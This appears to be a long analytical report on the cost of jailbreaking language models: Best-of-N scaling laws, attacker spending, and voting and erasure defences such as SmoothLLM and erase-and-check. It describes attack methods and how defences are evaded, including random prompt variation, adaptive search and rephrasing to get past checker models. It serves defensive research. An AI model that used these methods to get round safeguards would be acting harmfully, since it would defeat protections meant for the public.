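FAR.AI tested these four models between late June and mid-July 2026. Newer tests measure success rates rather than this kind of price. In November 2026, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine tested Kimi K3.1 Pro for FAR.AI (*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*). The model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when the testers used one short, reusable text. An attacker who has that text needs hardly any further search.

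If attempts are independent, Gray Swan's November success rates on chemical-weapons requests imply that an attacker needs an average of about 71 attempts to get one answer from GPT-6.2 Astra and 18 to get one from Gemini 4 Neon. Even at 10 cents per attempt, that is about $7 for Astra and $2 for Neon. These figures leave out the cost of writing the attacks, many of which came from Gray Swan's public competitions. An attacker with a long project would also have to pay again for every answer.

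### How much a defence multiplies the cost

A price for one model doesn't show how much of it is due to a particular defence. Miah and colleagues therefore compare the same attack with and without their reasoning defence, TRACE, using what they call the Defense Robustness Index:

index = (effort per request ÷ success rate, with the defence) ÷ (effort per request ÷ success rate, without it).

The index is the product of two changes. The attack may succeed on fewer requests, and it may take more effort on each one. The published success rates make it possible to separate them:

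| Attack | Success without defence | Success with TRACE | Multiple from fewer successes | Multiple from more effort per request | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 20.8% | 4.4 | 1.5 | 6.4 |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 14.2% | 5.2 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 4.2% | 10.8 | 1.1 | 11.9 |
| Chain-of-Attacks | 98.3% | 21.7% | 4.5 | 2.5 | 11.5 |
| ICON | 86.7% | 1.7% | 52 | 2.3 | 121.9 |
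| FITD | 80.8% | 20.0% | 4.0 | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| AMA | 48.3% | 19.2% | 2.5 | 1.2 | 3.1 |

Most of the increase comes from fewer successes. Effort per request rises much less, partly because each attack stops after a fixed number of turns or attempts. A real attacker could continue past that limit, and the index does not measure whether the extra effort would succeed.

Other defences in the same tests worked well against some attacks and hardly at all against others. Llama Guard 3, Meta's checker model, raised the effort per success 4.8-fold for FITD but left it unchanged for X-Teaming and Chain-of-Attacks. Another defence, which filters conversations by their direction, had an index of 31.3 for ICON and 1.1 for Chain-of-Attacks. An average across attacks would make this second defence look strong, but an attacker could choose Chain-of-Attacks.

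TRACE's index of 3.1 for AMA is therefore more useful to a provider than its 122 for ICON. But the attack with the lowest index does not necessarily use the least compute. An attack that needs very little compute at first can still be the best choice after that amount rises sixfold. Comparing the attacks properly would require a common unit, such as FLOPs or dollars, which the index is designed not to use.

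The index also depends on the model being defended, so a provider cannot assume that an index measured on another company's model will hold for its own. In Miah and colleagues' ten-attempt test on Llama 3.1, the average number of attempts rose from 3.5 to 8.0, which together with the lower success rate gives an index of 5.4. When they gave the same training to Qwen3, a model of about the same size, average attempts rose from 3.4 to 9.2 and the success rate fell from 95.8% to 16.7%, for an index of 15.5.

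None of the attacks was designed to defeat TRACE. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew the format of its reasoning might try to manipulate it or write prompts that avoid the warning signs it checks for. Such an attack could have a much lower index than 3.1.

### Why these prices are upper bounds

The prices in this section are upper bounds on what an attacker who already has the necessary tools would need to spend on compute, because somebody may find a cheaper attack. FAR.AI's $14,200 is a lower bound, but only for an attacker who picks candidates at random from FAR.AI's pool.

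Timm and colleagues left out attacks that learn from the live target. They say these attacks can work particularly well on the strongest models, where fixed prompts stop making progress. Running them on every model and every request would have cost the testers too much, but an attacker only needs to break one model.

AISI's researchers ran an automated search of this kind in February 2026. It took $330 and 660,000 queries to beat one classifier, and $210 and 800,000 queries to beat another. These prices are in the same range as FAR.AI's estimates for Grok and Gemini, although companies relied on both classifiers in their products. Each query cost about a twentieth of a cent for the first classifier and half that for the second, which is why the second search cost less despite using more queries.

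The $330 does not include the months AISI spent developing the search. If three months of work cost a hypothetical $45,000 in salary, the first success would cost $45,330. Anyone who later obtained the finished program would pay only for the queries. AISI also used accounts that were exempt from bans, so its figures leave out the cost of replacing blocked accounts.

A jailbreak can also take much less compute once an attacker adapts to a defence. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences they tested, and at that rate an attacker needs little more than one attempt on average. The saving is smaller than this suggests, because an adaptive attack takes work to prepare and may use many queries before it produces a prompt that works. Nasr and colleagues did not try to minimise that work or the number of queries, so their results can't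 be used to estimate how much compute an adaptive jailbreak needs.

The attacker's time can cost more than the computation. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Davies reports that jailbreaking a model for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, the cost would have risen from about $17 to $700, which is more than FAR.AI's formula gives for any jailbreak it found. FAR.AI's figures leave out this work because FAR.AI assumes the attacker already has its toolkit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore says the figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not what it would sell for.

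## How success grows with more attempts

In the model of both sides' compute, all requests were equally hard, so cutting the success rate per attempt tenfold meant the attacker needed ten times as many attempts. Real requests vary enormously in difficulty, which changes how much an attacker gains by trying again and therefore how much a lower success rate per attempt helps the defender.

### Best-of-N sampling

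Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured the gain from retrying with an attack that takes almost no skill. A program sends random variations of one prompt until the model complies or the program reaches N attempts. When the researchers put 159 harmful requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet once each in plain words, it complied with 0.6% of them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with none. Within 10,000 attempts per request, the attack worked on 78% and 50%. The table gives the share of requests on which it worked and the total cost:

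| Attempts per request | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54% for $1.61 | 42% for $4.33 | 34% for $6.76 | 8% for $17 |
| 100 | 64% for $3.21 | 49% for $8.66 | 41% for $14 | 11% for $34 |
| 1,000 | 85% for $32 | 74% for $87 | 63% for $135 | 30% for $343 |
| 10,000 | 95% for $321 | 89% for $866 | 78% for $1,352 | 50% for $3,428 |

An attacker could therefore jailbreak GPT-4o-mini on half the requests for under $2, while the last tenfold increase in attempts cost $289 and raised the success rate by only ten percentage points. Hughes and colleagues do not say whether these totals cover all 159 requests or just one, which makes a large difference to the cost per success. The judge accounted for 95% of the cost on GPT-4o-mini. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the prices are out of date, but researchers still disagree about how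 success grows with the number of attempts.

Best-of-N succeeds mostly by chance rather than by finding prompts that work reliably. When the researchers sent a successful prompt again, it worked only 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model.

Hughes and colleagues found that success followed a near power law,

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b),

where ASR is the share of requests on which the attack has worked within N attempts, and a and b are constants for each model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −log(ASR) was 0.89 after 100 attempts, 0.47 after 1,000 and 0.25 after 10,000, so each tenfold increase in attempts multiplied it by about 0.53. When success is close to 100%, −log(ASR) is nearly equal to the share of requests still unbroken. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict success at up to 10,000. Their predictions were off by an average of 4.6 percentage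 points.

### Why averaging produces a power law

The power law appears only in the average over many requests. If a single request succeeds with probability θ on each attempt, the probability that all N attempts fail is (1 − θ)^N, which falls exponentially as N grows.

Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success on half of all requests, a 1% chance on a quarter, a 0.1% chance on an eighth, and so on. After 10 attempts, 65% of requests are still unbroken. This falls to 33% after 100 attempts and 16% after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts breaks most of the remaining requests in one group but few in the harder groups, so the unbroken share roughly halves. This is a power law with an exponent of about 0.3, because 10^(−0.3) is about one half.

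Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the separate groups with a smooth spread of difficulty. They assume that θ follows a Beta distribution, whose two parameters α and β determine how the chances are spread between 0 and 1. The average chance is α/(α + β), and a small α means that many requests have a chance close to zero. The density of θ is

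θ^(α−1) (1 − θ)^(β−1) / B(α, β),

where the Beta function B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. To find the share of requests that survive N attempts, multiply this density by (1 − θ)^N and integrate over θ. The multiplication only adds N to the exponent of (1 − θ), so the integral is B(α, β + N)/B(α, β), and

ASR(N) = 1 − B(α, β + N)/B(α, β).

For large N, the unbroken share is close to a constant times N^(−α), which is a power law.

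Take α = 0.3 and β = 2.7, for an average chance of 10%. About 30% of requests are easy, with a chance above 10% per attempt, while 36% have a chance below 1% and 18% have a chance below 0.1%. The share of requests an attacker breaks is then:

| Attempts per request | Every request has a 10% chance | Beta distribution with a 10% average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 39% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 68% |
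| 1,000 | 100% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 92% |

A test with one attempt per request cannot distinguish these two cases. Feng and colleagues tested the formula on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, using 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which used each request's observed success rate as its true rate, was off by 12 points, largely because it gives a request that failed all 100 attempts no chance of succeeding later.

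### The dispute over the power law

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that there is no fixed exponent. Biroli made up to 10,000 attempts at each request on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Making ten times as many attempts reduces the unbroken share by a fifth if the exponent is 0.1, and a hundredfold if it is 2.

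Biroli's alternative comes from the physics of particles escaping from traps. Each request has a barrier, and the chance that an attempt succeeds falls exponentially with the barrier's height. The heights follow a bell curve, which makes extremely hard requests rarer than under a Beta distribution, so the share of requests still unbroken eventually falls faster than any power law. Biroli fitted both models to the first 100 attempts on two versions of Qwen2.5 and extrapolated to 10,000. The barrier model's estimate of the unbroken share was typically off by a factor of 1.2, while the Beta model's was off by a factor of 1.7 on one version and 1.9 on the other.

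Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, had already reported a departure from the power law. When they added adversarial text to the prompts, the share of requests that had not yet succeeded began to fall exponentially on some models. They attribute this to a strong attack giving even the safest request some minimum chance of success on each attempt. If some requests still have a chance arbitrarily close to zero, the power law continues, as it did for a stronger OpenAI model under attack.

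Biroli attributes the change to the size of the dataset. A test set has a limited number of requests, and once an attack has broken all but the hardest one, the curve shows only that request's exponential decline. To check this, Biroli repeated the analysis on random subsets of the requests and found that the exponential decline began earlier in smaller subsets. This is good evidence that dataset size explains the change in Biroli's data, but it does not rule out Halder and colleagues' explanation for the attacks they ran.

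The judges are a weak point in all of this work. Human reviewers agreed with only 14% of the successes that Biroli's main judge reported on one model, and with 79% of those from a stricter judge. More attempts give a judge more chances to report a false success. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it will report 63% of requests as broken within 1,000 attempts even if the model never gives a harmful answer. With the stricter judge, Biroli's model still extrapolated better than the Beta model, but as many as 43 of the 400 requests never succeeded.

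### Requests that survive 100 attempts

In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested SAGE, a defence that tells the model to assess a request before answering it. They made 100 attempts at each of 100 requests, disguising each request the same way every time. The attack succeeded on 67 requests with Llama 3.1 (8B), 22 with Qwen2.5 (7B) and 15 with Gemma 2 (9B), but only 24, 8 and 1 of these, respectively, produced specific, usable detail.

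On Qwen and Gemma, most requests survived all 100 attempts. A single Beta distribution gives every request some chance of yielding, so it predicts that an attacker with enough attempts will break them all. It cannot represent a request that never yields. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a share π of requests is unbreakable:

ASR(N) = (1 − π) × (1 − B(α, β + N)/B(α, β)).

Success then levels off at 1 − π, however long the attacker continues. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* also describes success with a curve that levels off, in this case as the attacker's computation grows.

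A request that survives 100 attempts is not necessarily unbreakable. On Gemma, the average chance of success per attempt was 0.22%. If every request had exactly that chance, about 80 of the 100 would survive, which is close to the 85 that did. On Qwen, the average was 1.77%, and only 17 would survive if all requests were equally hard, so their difficulty clearly varies. But a Beta distribution with α = 0.074 and β = 4.1 reproduces both the 1.77% average and the 22 successes without any unbreakable requests. Under that distribution, 1,000 attempts per request would break about 34 of the 100, whereas the number would stay at 22 if the other 78 were unbreakable. A provider would need a longer test to learn whether the defence stops these requests or only delays them.

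### Comparing attacks on the same number of calls

Some attacks gain more from extra attempts than others. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares 11 attacks using the same budget of target calls, each of which is one answer from the model under attack. Every attack needs target calls, and outsiders can count them, but they can only guess how many FLOPs a closed model uses. Providers also limit calls and may suspend accounts that make too many suspicious ones.

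Which attack succeeded more often depended on how many calls the attacker could make. The TAP attack uses a second model to revise the prompt after each answer. On Llama 3.1 (8B), it succeeded on 60.5% of requests within 5 calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N, but within 100 calls Best-of-N led 96.0% to 91.5%. Feng and colleagues saw a similar reversal on GPT-4.1-mini, where Best-of-N started behind an attack that uses a specially trained model but overtook it by the 15th attempt. A provider that reliably stops attackers after five calls should therefore worry more about TAP than Best-of-N, but the opposite is true if it allows hundreds.

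Across five target models, Best-of-N succeeded on an average of 81.3% of requests within 100 calls, more than any attack that used a second model except ReNeLLM. ReNeLLM succeeded on 98.7% and needed an average of 3.9 calls per request, because it does much of its rewriting on the attacker's own model before sending anything to the target. Because such an attack makes so few calls, raising the price of each call would add little to its cost, and limiting the number of calls would do little to stop it.

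These success rates are probably too high because the judge was Llama Guard 4, a checker model. Zhang et al. found that a checker used as a judge may flag an answer that merely repeats the harmful request. In one of their tests, a different checker counted 58 more requests out of 100 as broken than a judge that looked for actual harmful help. He et al. used a stricter judge when they tested their own attack on GPT-5, which is newer than the five models in the main comparison. The attack worked on 85% of requests within 20 calls.

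### What a tenfold cut is worth

The shape of the average curve doesn't matter to an attacker who wants the answer to one particular request. Cutting the chance of success per attempt tenfold still means that attacker needs ten times as many attempts. The models differ only in what they predict for a whole set of requests.

If the defence divides every request's chance of success per attempt by ten, this has almost the same effect as giving the attacker a tenth of the attempts. The table shows the share of requests an attacker breaks before and after this cut. The barrier model row uses the values Biroli fitted to Qwen2.5 (7B), where the median request had about a 1.2% chance per attempt.

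| Model of difficulty | 100 attempts: before | 100 attempts: after | 10,000 attempts: before | 10,000 attempts: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 10% chance | over 99.9% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Beta distribution with a 10% average | 68% | 38% | 92% | 84% |
| Biroli's barrier model | 63% | 23% | 99.6% | 93% |
| Half unbreakable, half with a 20% chance | 50% | 43% | 50% | 50% |

In the first three rows, the cut protects 30 to 40 percent of requests from an attacker who makes 100 attempts, but at most 8 percent from one who makes 10,000. A lower success rate per attempt therefore helps a provider much more if it can also limit the number of attempts. In the last row, the cut makes little difference against either attacker, because half the requests were already safe and the other half are still easy enough to break.

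Actual defences reduce the chance of success more for some requests than for others. On Llama 3.1, SAGE cut the average success rate per attempt about elevenfold, from 50% to 4.7%, and the number of requests that Zhang and colleagues could break within 100 attempts fell from 95 to 67. On Gemma, the checker model Llama Guard 3 cut the average by a similar factor, from about 52% to 4.4%, but the number of breakable requests fell from 97 to 10. With SAGE, Gemma's average was far lower, about 0.2%, yet the attack broke 12 requests, slightly more than with Llama Guard 3.

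The likely reason is that with SAGE, the model assesses the request again in every answer, and its choice of words is partly random, so each attempt is another chance for the assessment to go wrong. Llama Guard 3 judges only the prompt, and the attacker sent the same prompt every time, so further attempts rarely helped once it had blocked a request.

The checker's advantage depended on the attacker not changing the prompt. On Llama 3.1, the attack got 13 requests past Llama Guard 3 when it repeated one prompt, and 57 when it varied the wording. A provider that measures a tenfold cut with repeated prompts may therefore count requests as safe that an attacker could get through by rephrasing them.

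## Running altered copies and voting

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, turned the idea of voting over altered copies into a defence with four steps:

1. The defence makes N copies of the prompt and changes a random share of the characters in each.
2. The model answers every copy.
3. A judge marks each answer 1 if it is a jailbreak and 0 if it is not.
4. The defence takes a majority vote and returns a randomly chosen answer that agrees with it.

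If Q₁ to Q_N are the altered copies and JB is the judge's mark, the vote is

V = 1 if (1/N) × Σ JB(LLM(Qⱼ)) > 1/2, and V = 0 otherwise.

A tie therefore counts in the defender's favour. The provider can choose a threshold other than 1/2.

The model writes one answer for each altered copy, so ten copies take ten times the compute of a single answer, plus the compute for the judge. Waiting time rises much less. On Vicuna, an early open model with 13 billion parameters, going from two copies to ten raised the time per prompt from about 3.5 to 4.2 seconds.

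In the first tests, GCG, a gradient search that adds a string of odd text to a request, worked on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% to Llama 2 when neither model was defended. Running more than six copies with randomly replaced characters cut both rates to below 1%. Even two copies cut them to about 14% and 3%, partly because a strict majority of two requires both copies to jailbreak the model. The defence was less effective against PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the request in ordinary language. Ten copies cut PAIR's success rate from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4. All these models are now several generations old.

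Robey and colleagues also compared the two sides' computation. GCG makes about 256,000 queries to produce one string, while the defence makes at most about 20 to answer a prompt, so they concluded that the attacker bears most of the burden. But the defender makes the extra queries for every user. With ten copies, a service that receives a million prompts a day would make 256,000 extra queries in about 41 minutes.

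### What ten more copies buy

Let p be the chance that one altered copy still jailbreaks the model. The vote fails if more than half the copies do, which has probability

Σ C(N, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(N − j), summed over every j greater than N/2,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j copies out of N.

If p is 0.2, the vote fails 0.64% of the time with ten copies and 0.06% with twenty. An attacker who keeps resubmitting the prompt needs about 108 requests for an even chance of success against ten copies, and about 1,230 against twenty. Doubling the defender's computation has multiplied the number of requests by 11. The result is very different for other values of p:

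| Chance per copy (p) | Vote fails, 10 copies | Vote fails, 20 copies | Requests for an even chance, 10 copies | Requests for an even chance, 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.015% | 0.00007% | 4,700 | 980,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.64% | 0.06% | 108 | 1,230 |
| 0.3 | 4.7% | 1.7% | 14 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 17% | 13% | 4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 41% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 63% | 76% | 1 | 1 |

Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely. When p is well below one half, each added copy multiplies the defense's chance of failure by roughly 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 0.8 when p is 0.2. This is the exponential growth that defenders hope for. When p is 0.6, the same ten extra copies help the attacker, whose chance of success rises from 63% to 76%.

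Adding copies can be a bad bargain for the provider even when the number of requests an attacker needs grows exponentially. On the imaginary service that answers a million queries a day at one cent each, ten copies cost $100,000 a day and twenty cost $200,000, before any judging. With p at 0.2, the attacker needs an average of 157 requests against ten copies and 1,775 against twenty. If the price stays at one cent, the attacker's cost per success rises from $1.57 to $17.75, and the marginal cost ratio is 0.00016. If the provider passes the whole cost on to its users, the attacker's cost per success rises from about $16 to $355, but honest customers pay the extra $100,000 a day.

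### Prompts that survive alteration

An attacker who knows about the vote will look for prompts with p above one half. If one in ten of the attacker's prompts has a p of 0.6, the rest have a p of 0.2, and the attacker can't tell which is which, then an attacker who tries a different prompt each time needs about ten requests for an even chance of success against ten copies and about nine against twenty. The attacker needs fewer requests against twenty copies because the extra copies let through more of the strong prompts, which account for nearly all the successes, even though they stop more of the weak ones.

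Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, made ten copies of each prompt, altered 10% of each copy, and took a vote across the responses. When they changed characters, GCG's success rate fell from 95% to between 3% and 10%, but PAIR's fell only from 98% to between 72% and 78%. GCG's strings depend on their exact characters, so a few wrong letters ruin them, whereas PAIR's prompts are persuasive prose that can still work with typing errors. Changing whole words worked worse against GCG but better against PAIR, which still succeeded 50% to 60% of the time.

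Lin and colleagues also found that the success rate depended more on how much of the prompt they altered than on the number of copies. The table above suggests this is because stronger alteration can push a prompt's p from above one half to below it, which more copies cannot do. But stronger alteration also damages honest questions.

### Retries and fixed seeds

The 108 requests in the example can all be the same prompt, because the defence draws new alterations each time. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. They studied image classifiers that vote over noisy copies of a picture. The chance that the classifier was right on every attempt fell as the attacker resubmitted the picture if the classifier drew fresh noise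 each time, but stayed level if it reused the same noise.

A language model provider could do something similar by computing the random seed, which determines the alterations, from the prompt and a secret key, so that the same prompt always gets the same alterations. The provider would also have to fix the randomness in the model's choice of words, or repeated attempts would still give different answers. In the example, 0.64% of first attempts with such a prompt would succeed, and resubmitting a failed prompt would not help.

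The attacker can get a new seed, and so new alterations, by changing a comma. Sending 108 slightly different prompts is then about as good as 108 retries. The provider can make this less convenient by ignoring spacing and punctuation when it computes the seed, but it can't ignore every change of wording. With a fixed seed, a prompt that gets through once also gets through every time, so the attacker can share that exact text. Lucas and colleagues tested only identical resubmissions, so they did not measure how much protection remains against small edits.

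Fixed noise can also be easier to attack. One image defence adds noise and then removes it. Against an attacker with full access to the model, its accuracy was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with a single fixed pattern and 83% when it alternated between two patterns. Secret seeds that change with each prompt should be harder to exploit than a single fixed pattern, but Lucas and colleagues did not test them.

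### Rewriting instead of scrambling

Semantic smoothing alters the copies by rewriting them instead of adding random typing errors. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) had a model rewrite each copy in one of seven ways, such as summarising it, translating it or correcting its spelling. A summary may drop the fictional setting that made a harmful request look acceptable. Each copy needs one model call to rewrite it, one to answer it and one to judge the answer, so N copies take 3N calls, or 30 calls for ten copies.

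Semantic smoothing can use a small network to choose how to rewrite each prompt. The network learned to prefer summaries for jailbreaks and light corrections for honest requests. It cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna to 20%, compared with 44% when the rewriting method was chosen at random. The network had trained on other examples of PAIR and GCG, so an unfamiliar attack may succeed more than 20% of the time.

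Disrupt-and-Rectify smoothing combines the two approaches. It scrambles each copy of the prompt, has a model turn the result back into fluent text, and then takes a vote over the answers. When Lin and colleagues tested it on a smaller Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 20% of requests, compared with 52% against SmoothLLM. Using ten copies took 7.7 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.7 for a single run. Two copies took 1.6 seconds and worked almost as well against GCG, but they did not report the same comparison for PAIR.

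Voting only on the start of the answer saves some computation. Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, added noise to the numbers that represent each word inside the model and chose each of the first 20 tokens by a vote over ten noisy copies. The model then continued from the unaltered prompt, on the theory that an answer that begins with a refusal will usually remain one. Longer prompts reduce the saving, because the model still has to read every copy. With a 600-token prompt and a 400-token answer, the overhead is about 620%, compared with 900% for voting on the whole answer. With a 100-token prompt and a 900-token answer, it is about 120%.

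### Erasing every possible addition

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, which erases up to d tokens from a prompt in different ways and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version, rather than taking a majority vote. If an attacker has added up to d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions must be the original request. The defence will therefore catch every such attack if the filter recognises the request as harmful without the added tokens.

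The number of checks depends on where the attacker may have put the extra tokens. For a prompt of n tokens:

| Possible additions | Growth in checks | Checks if n = 100 and d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | d | 21 |
| One block anywhere | nd | about 2,000 |
| Two blocks anywhere | (nd)² | about 4 million |
| Scattered anywhere | n^d | over 500 quintillion |

With scattered tokens, the number of checks the defender needs grows exponentially. In the last row, guarding against a 21st token would nearly quadruple the total, while adding that token takes the attacker almost no extra compute. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scatters tokens this way, and checking for additions at the end takes a manageable amount of compute, especially with a small classifier as the filter. They also found that checking a random 30% of the shortened prompts detected more than 90% of GCG attacks,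 but this version has no guarantee.

Using Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues certified that the full defence would catch 92% of their harmful requests, whatever string of up to d tokens an attacker added. The certificate does not cover an attacker who rewrites the request, because erasing words from a paraphrase may not produce text the filter would recognise as harmful.

### What the guarantees assume

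Robey and colleagues' guarantee for SmoothLLM depends on the assumption that the added string is "k-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak fails if and only if at least k of the string's characters change. The chance that an altered copy fails to jailbreak the model is then the chance that random alteration changes at least k characters of the string, which can be calculated by counting the possible alterations. Putting that chance into the voting formula gives the probability that the defence succeeds.

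The result depends on k, the number of characters in the added string that must change for the jailbreak to fail. The average prompt in the Llama 2 tests had 168 characters, 96 of them in the added string. Altering 5% of the prompt replaces eight characters. By the paper's formula, this defeats the jailbreak in about 99% of copies if k is 2, 51% if k is 5 and 1% if k is 8. With ten copies, the vote would stop the jailbreak almost every time if k is 2, about two times in three if k is 5 and almost never if k is 8. The provider doesn't know k for a prompt it has never seen, and the attacker can search for strings with a high k.

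Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters and found that it did not hold. As they changed more characters, the attack success rate fell steeply at first and then levelled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2, the curve was roughly

success rate = 0.292 × e^(−0.376i) + 0.013,

where i is the number of characters changed. They therefore replaced the strict assumption with a probabilistic one: once at least k characters of the added string have changed, a copy still jailbreaks the model with probability at most ε. In their worked example, an ε of 5% leads to a k of 6, and ten copies are enough for a 95% chance of stopping the attack.

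This is more realistic, but ε comes from tests of known attacks, and the guarantee assumes the attacker does not adapt to the defence. PAIR had a higher floor than GCG, so it needs a different ε or k. Estimating ε from an average over many prompts is also a problem. An average of 5% could mean that every prompt has a 5% chance per copy, and a vote over ten copies would then fail about three times in a million. It could also mean that one prompt in twenty survives every alteration, and the vote would then fail on 5% of prompts however many copies the provider ran.

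Lin and colleagues' theorem applies to any way of altering prompts. Let α be the chance that the model refuses a single altered copy. The vote refuses with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

An α of at least 98% with ten copies, 84% with twenty or 65% with a hundred is enough for a 99% chance of refusal. Lin and colleagues describe this condition as required, but their proof shows only that it is sufficient. In the example with p at 0.2, α is only 80%, yet ten copies stop the attack 99.36% of the time.

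The theorem shows that voting improves on a good refusal rate for one copy, but it doesn't establish that the rate for one copy is good. To relate that rate to the amount of alteration, Lin and colleagues assume without proof that α rises at least in proportion to the share of the prompt they alter. This assumption fails for a prompt written to survive alteration. The guarantees for voting also assume that the judge classifies answers correctly. If the judge mistakes a certain kind of harmful answer for a harmless one, it can do so on all ten copies.

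### Adaptive attacks

Robey and colleagues tried to attack their own defence, SmoothLLM. GCG needs gradients, which SmoothLLM's random alterations and vote don't provide, so they ran GCG on a similar defence that alters tokens instead of characters. The resulting prompts worked no better on SmoothLLM than prompts prepared on an undefended model. This is little evidence of how SmoothLLM would fare against PAIR, which needs only the model's answers.

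Ji and colleagues ran PAIR and AutoDAN, which gradually refines handwritten jailbreaks, directly against several defended models. The table compares the share of requests on which these attacks worked on Vicuna with the share for prompts prepared on the undefended model:

| Defence | PAIR, prepared beforehand | PAIR, adaptive | AutoDAN, prepared beforehand | AutoDAN, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
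| None | 100% | 76% | 100% | 90% |
| SmoothLLM, replacing characters | 46% | 48% | 56% | 56% |
| Erase-and-check | 10% | 28% | 2% | 60% |
| Semantic smoothing, learned choice | 20% | 34% | 26% | 42% |

Erase-and-check looked nearly perfect against prepared AutoDAN prompts, but AutoDAN succeeded on 60% of requests once it could search for prompts that got past the defence. The version in this test erased only from the end of the prompt, and AutoDAN changes much more than the end. SmoothLLM's results hardly changed, perhaps because so many of the prepared prompts already got past it. AutoDAN needs the probabilities the model assigns to each word, which outsiders often cannot see.

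In Lin and colleagues' tests, adapting PAIR raised its success rate on Vicuna from 52% to 60% against SmoothLLM and from 20% to 22% against Disrupt-and-Rectify smoothing. Ji and colleagues used 50 requests, so each request changes the success rate by two percentage points, and small differences between defences mean little. Neither group reported results for much longer searches, like those Nasr and colleagues ran against other defences, so the adaptive success rates are best read as minimums.

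### What alteration does to ordinary answers

SmoothLLM also answers honest users from altered copies of their prompts. Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3% when SmoothLLM used twenty copies and altered 5% of each in one continuous stretch. With only two copies, the score fell to 58.0%, so extra copies reduce the loss of accuracy for honest users as well as stopping some attacks.

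Performance drops more on detailed instructions, because a few wrong characters can destroy a requirement about length or format. Hase and colleagues found that SmoothLLM cut the rate at which Vicuna followed such instructions from 47% to 24%. In Ji and colleagues' tests, the rate fell from 46.8% to 18.7%. A provider would use ten times as much compute to run a model that fails at about half the tasks it used to manage.

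Rewriting prompts does less damage. Semantic smoothing with the learned choice of rewriting method kept Vicuna's score at 44.2%, though Llama 2's fell from 44.7% to 31.1%. Erase-and-check leaves the prompts it accepts unchanged but rejects too many safe ones. Kumar and colleagues found that it wrongly rejected 3% of safe prompts with Llama 2 as the filter. On the more varied requests Ji and colleagues used, it wrongly rejected 25% to 27% with Llama 2 and 3% to 4% with GPT-3.5.

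A provider can avoid damaged answers by using the altered copies only for the vote and then answering the original prompt. Robey and colleagues describe a variant that does this whenever the vote detects no jailbreak, and report that it followed instructions as well as the undefended model and stopped about as many attacks as before. Their description must leave something out, because if alteration breaks a jailbreak, the vote would detect no jailbreak and the model would answer the original prompt, in which the jailbreak still works.

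Disrupt-and-Rectify smoothing avoids this problem by refusing the user if the model refuses most of the copies, and otherwise having the model answer the original prompt. With this defense, Vicuna followed instructions 36.7% of the time, compared with 38.1% undefended and 19.8% with SmoothLLM. Attackers also benefit, because a jailbreak that passes the vote gets an answer to the attacker's unaltered prompt.

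## Letting the model reason longer

A provider can run a model once on the original prompt and let it reason longer before it answers, instead of running it on several altered copies. Each extra step of reasoning may give the model another chance to recognize a disguised harmful request. Longer reasoning also often improves answers to legitimate questions.

Suppose every 100 tokens of reasoning gave the model an independent 10% chance of spotting a jailbreak. The jailbreak would get past 100 tokens 90% of the time, 1,600 tokens 19% of the time, and 16,000 tokens about once in 20 million tries, so the attacker's work would grow exponentially with the length of the reasoning. But later reasoning may build on an earlier mistake, and then the extra tokens add little.

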